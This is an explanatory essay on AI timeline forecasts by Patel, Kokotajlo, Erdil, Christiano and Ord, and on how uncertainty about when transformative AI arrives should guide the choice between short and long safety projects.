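Some forecasts changed just as quickly. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that it would arrive by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. An important reason was AI's progress in mathematics. AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics because developers can easily test whether a new method makes training more efficient.

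Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify much confidence that it could. But he too now expects human-level AI sooner than he once did. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and a colleague thought it would take another three decades.

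Mowshowitz (2026) reports another short forecast in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The table compares these forecasts with Ord's, but the dates are not strictly comparable because the forecasters mean different things by advanced AI.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
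| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world and doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |

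Forecasts can also move back and forth. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 2027. In September 2025, he told Rodriguez (2025) that human-level AI could arrive by 2029. By March 2026, his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually every mental task was 2030, but in November he expected superintelligence in 2027.

Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, nobody should hold a narrow forecast. Even Kokotajlo's March forecast was very broad. Its most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would summarise it as "you have no idea when it will happen". He considers that better than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five.

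### Which projects are worth starting

A forecast matters more for choosing among safety projects than for deciding whether to do any. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the deadline falls within one year and a 60% chance that it falls within five. A one-year project then has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project has a 40% chance. A funder who can pay for only one should choose the five-year project if it would do more than twice as much good if finished in time.

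If new evidence raises the chance of the deadline arriving to 40% within one year and 80% within five, the one-year project has a 60% chance of finishing in time and the five-year project has a 20% chance. The five-year project must now be more than three times as valuable to be the better choice. One that is two and a half times as valuable no longer qualifies, but one that is ten times as valuable still does.

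Comparing long and short projects is harder when a researcher who finishes a one-year project can start another. If the deadline is equally likely to fall in each of the second to fifth years, five consecutive one-year projects might finish in time with probabilities of 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. On average, three of them are ready before the deadline. To match them, a single five-year project with a 40% chance of finishing in time must be worth 7.5 times as much as one short project, compared with five times if there were no deadline. The requirement is lower if the long project produces something useful each year. A new research institute can publish papers and train students long before it is fully established, but a half-finished book is usually of little use.

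Some of the most valuable work takes years. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building a movement and training students. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. Governments now compete for the field's experts. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they had destroyed bombers. Each side sawed the bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway, where the other's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, and he complains that many who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.

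Political and economic conditions would also be different if transformative AI came later. If it came in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies would probably be the same as now. By 2035 there would be a different president, China might have a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment might have changed what voters would accept. A European rival to the American companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but Ord thinks it could be the most important project of all if there were ten years left. He therefore warns against plans that depend too closely on who is in power today.

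Work on early deadlines has its own advantages, because fewer people are doing it now than will be later and society would be least prepared if AI arrived soon. Ord thinks governments do too little of this work, while people who specialise in AI safety may do too much of it. One person can't prepare properly for every possible date, so he wants some people to specialise in work that produces results within a year or two and others in work that takes a decade. If they all chose one-year projects, nobody would have done the slower work if the deadline turned out to be more than five years away, which has a 40% chance in the first example.

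### Giving up too early and relaxing too early

People who follow AI forecasts may abandon long projects each time timelines shorten. Ord was unsure whether to write *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought human-level AI might be too close. Many people now working on those threats have told him that the book inspired them. Afterwards he thought there was no time for another book, but he has changed his mind. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so another book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

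The success of *The Precipice* doesn't prove that writing it was a good bet, because people can look back on such a book only if AI did not arrive first. The 80% figure also depends on Ord's forecast. If Patel is right about 2030, a book started now would probably come too late.

Someone partway through a long project should also count only the time still needed. A researcher three years into a five-year project needs two more, and has a 70% chance of finishing on the forecast of 20% within one year and 60% within five. A researcher who drops the current project whenever a new forecast appears could go ten years without finishing a long one.

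The opposite mistake is to relax when a predicted year passes quietly. On the same forecast, with the later chances spread evenly, there is a 50% chance that the deadline falls within the next four years. If a year passes without the deadline arriving, the chance that it falls within the following four years is 40/80, which is again 50%, so nobody has gained any time.

A year without disaster can still be evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Suppose you think two forecasters are equally likely to be right. One gives a 50% chance of disaster every year and the other gives 5%, so your estimate for the first year is 27.5%. If that year passes without disaster, the chance that the more worried forecaster is right falls to about 34%, and your estimate for the next year falls to about 21%. That is a reason to worry somewhat less, but not to stop preparing.

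Even without a missed forecast, politicians may be tempted to relax by picking whichever date suits them from a broad range. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. Governments also can't wait for the experts to agree, because that will probably happen only when transformative AI is about to arrive, leaving time only for hasty and crude measures.

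Forecasters make this mistake more likely when they give a single year. Ord expects trouble in 2027, because the media reported the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although the project meant it as an illustration. Hastings-Woodhouse searched hard for specific predictions by AI safety researchers that had already failed and found very few. But she thinks an accusation of crying wolf would be much fairer if little has changed in five or ten years, because so many forecasts now point to the next few years. Kokotajlo's March figures put the chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2028 at about one in four, so its absence then would be only weak evidence against them. It would be stronger evidence against his November forecast, in which he gave such AI a better than even chance of arriving by then.
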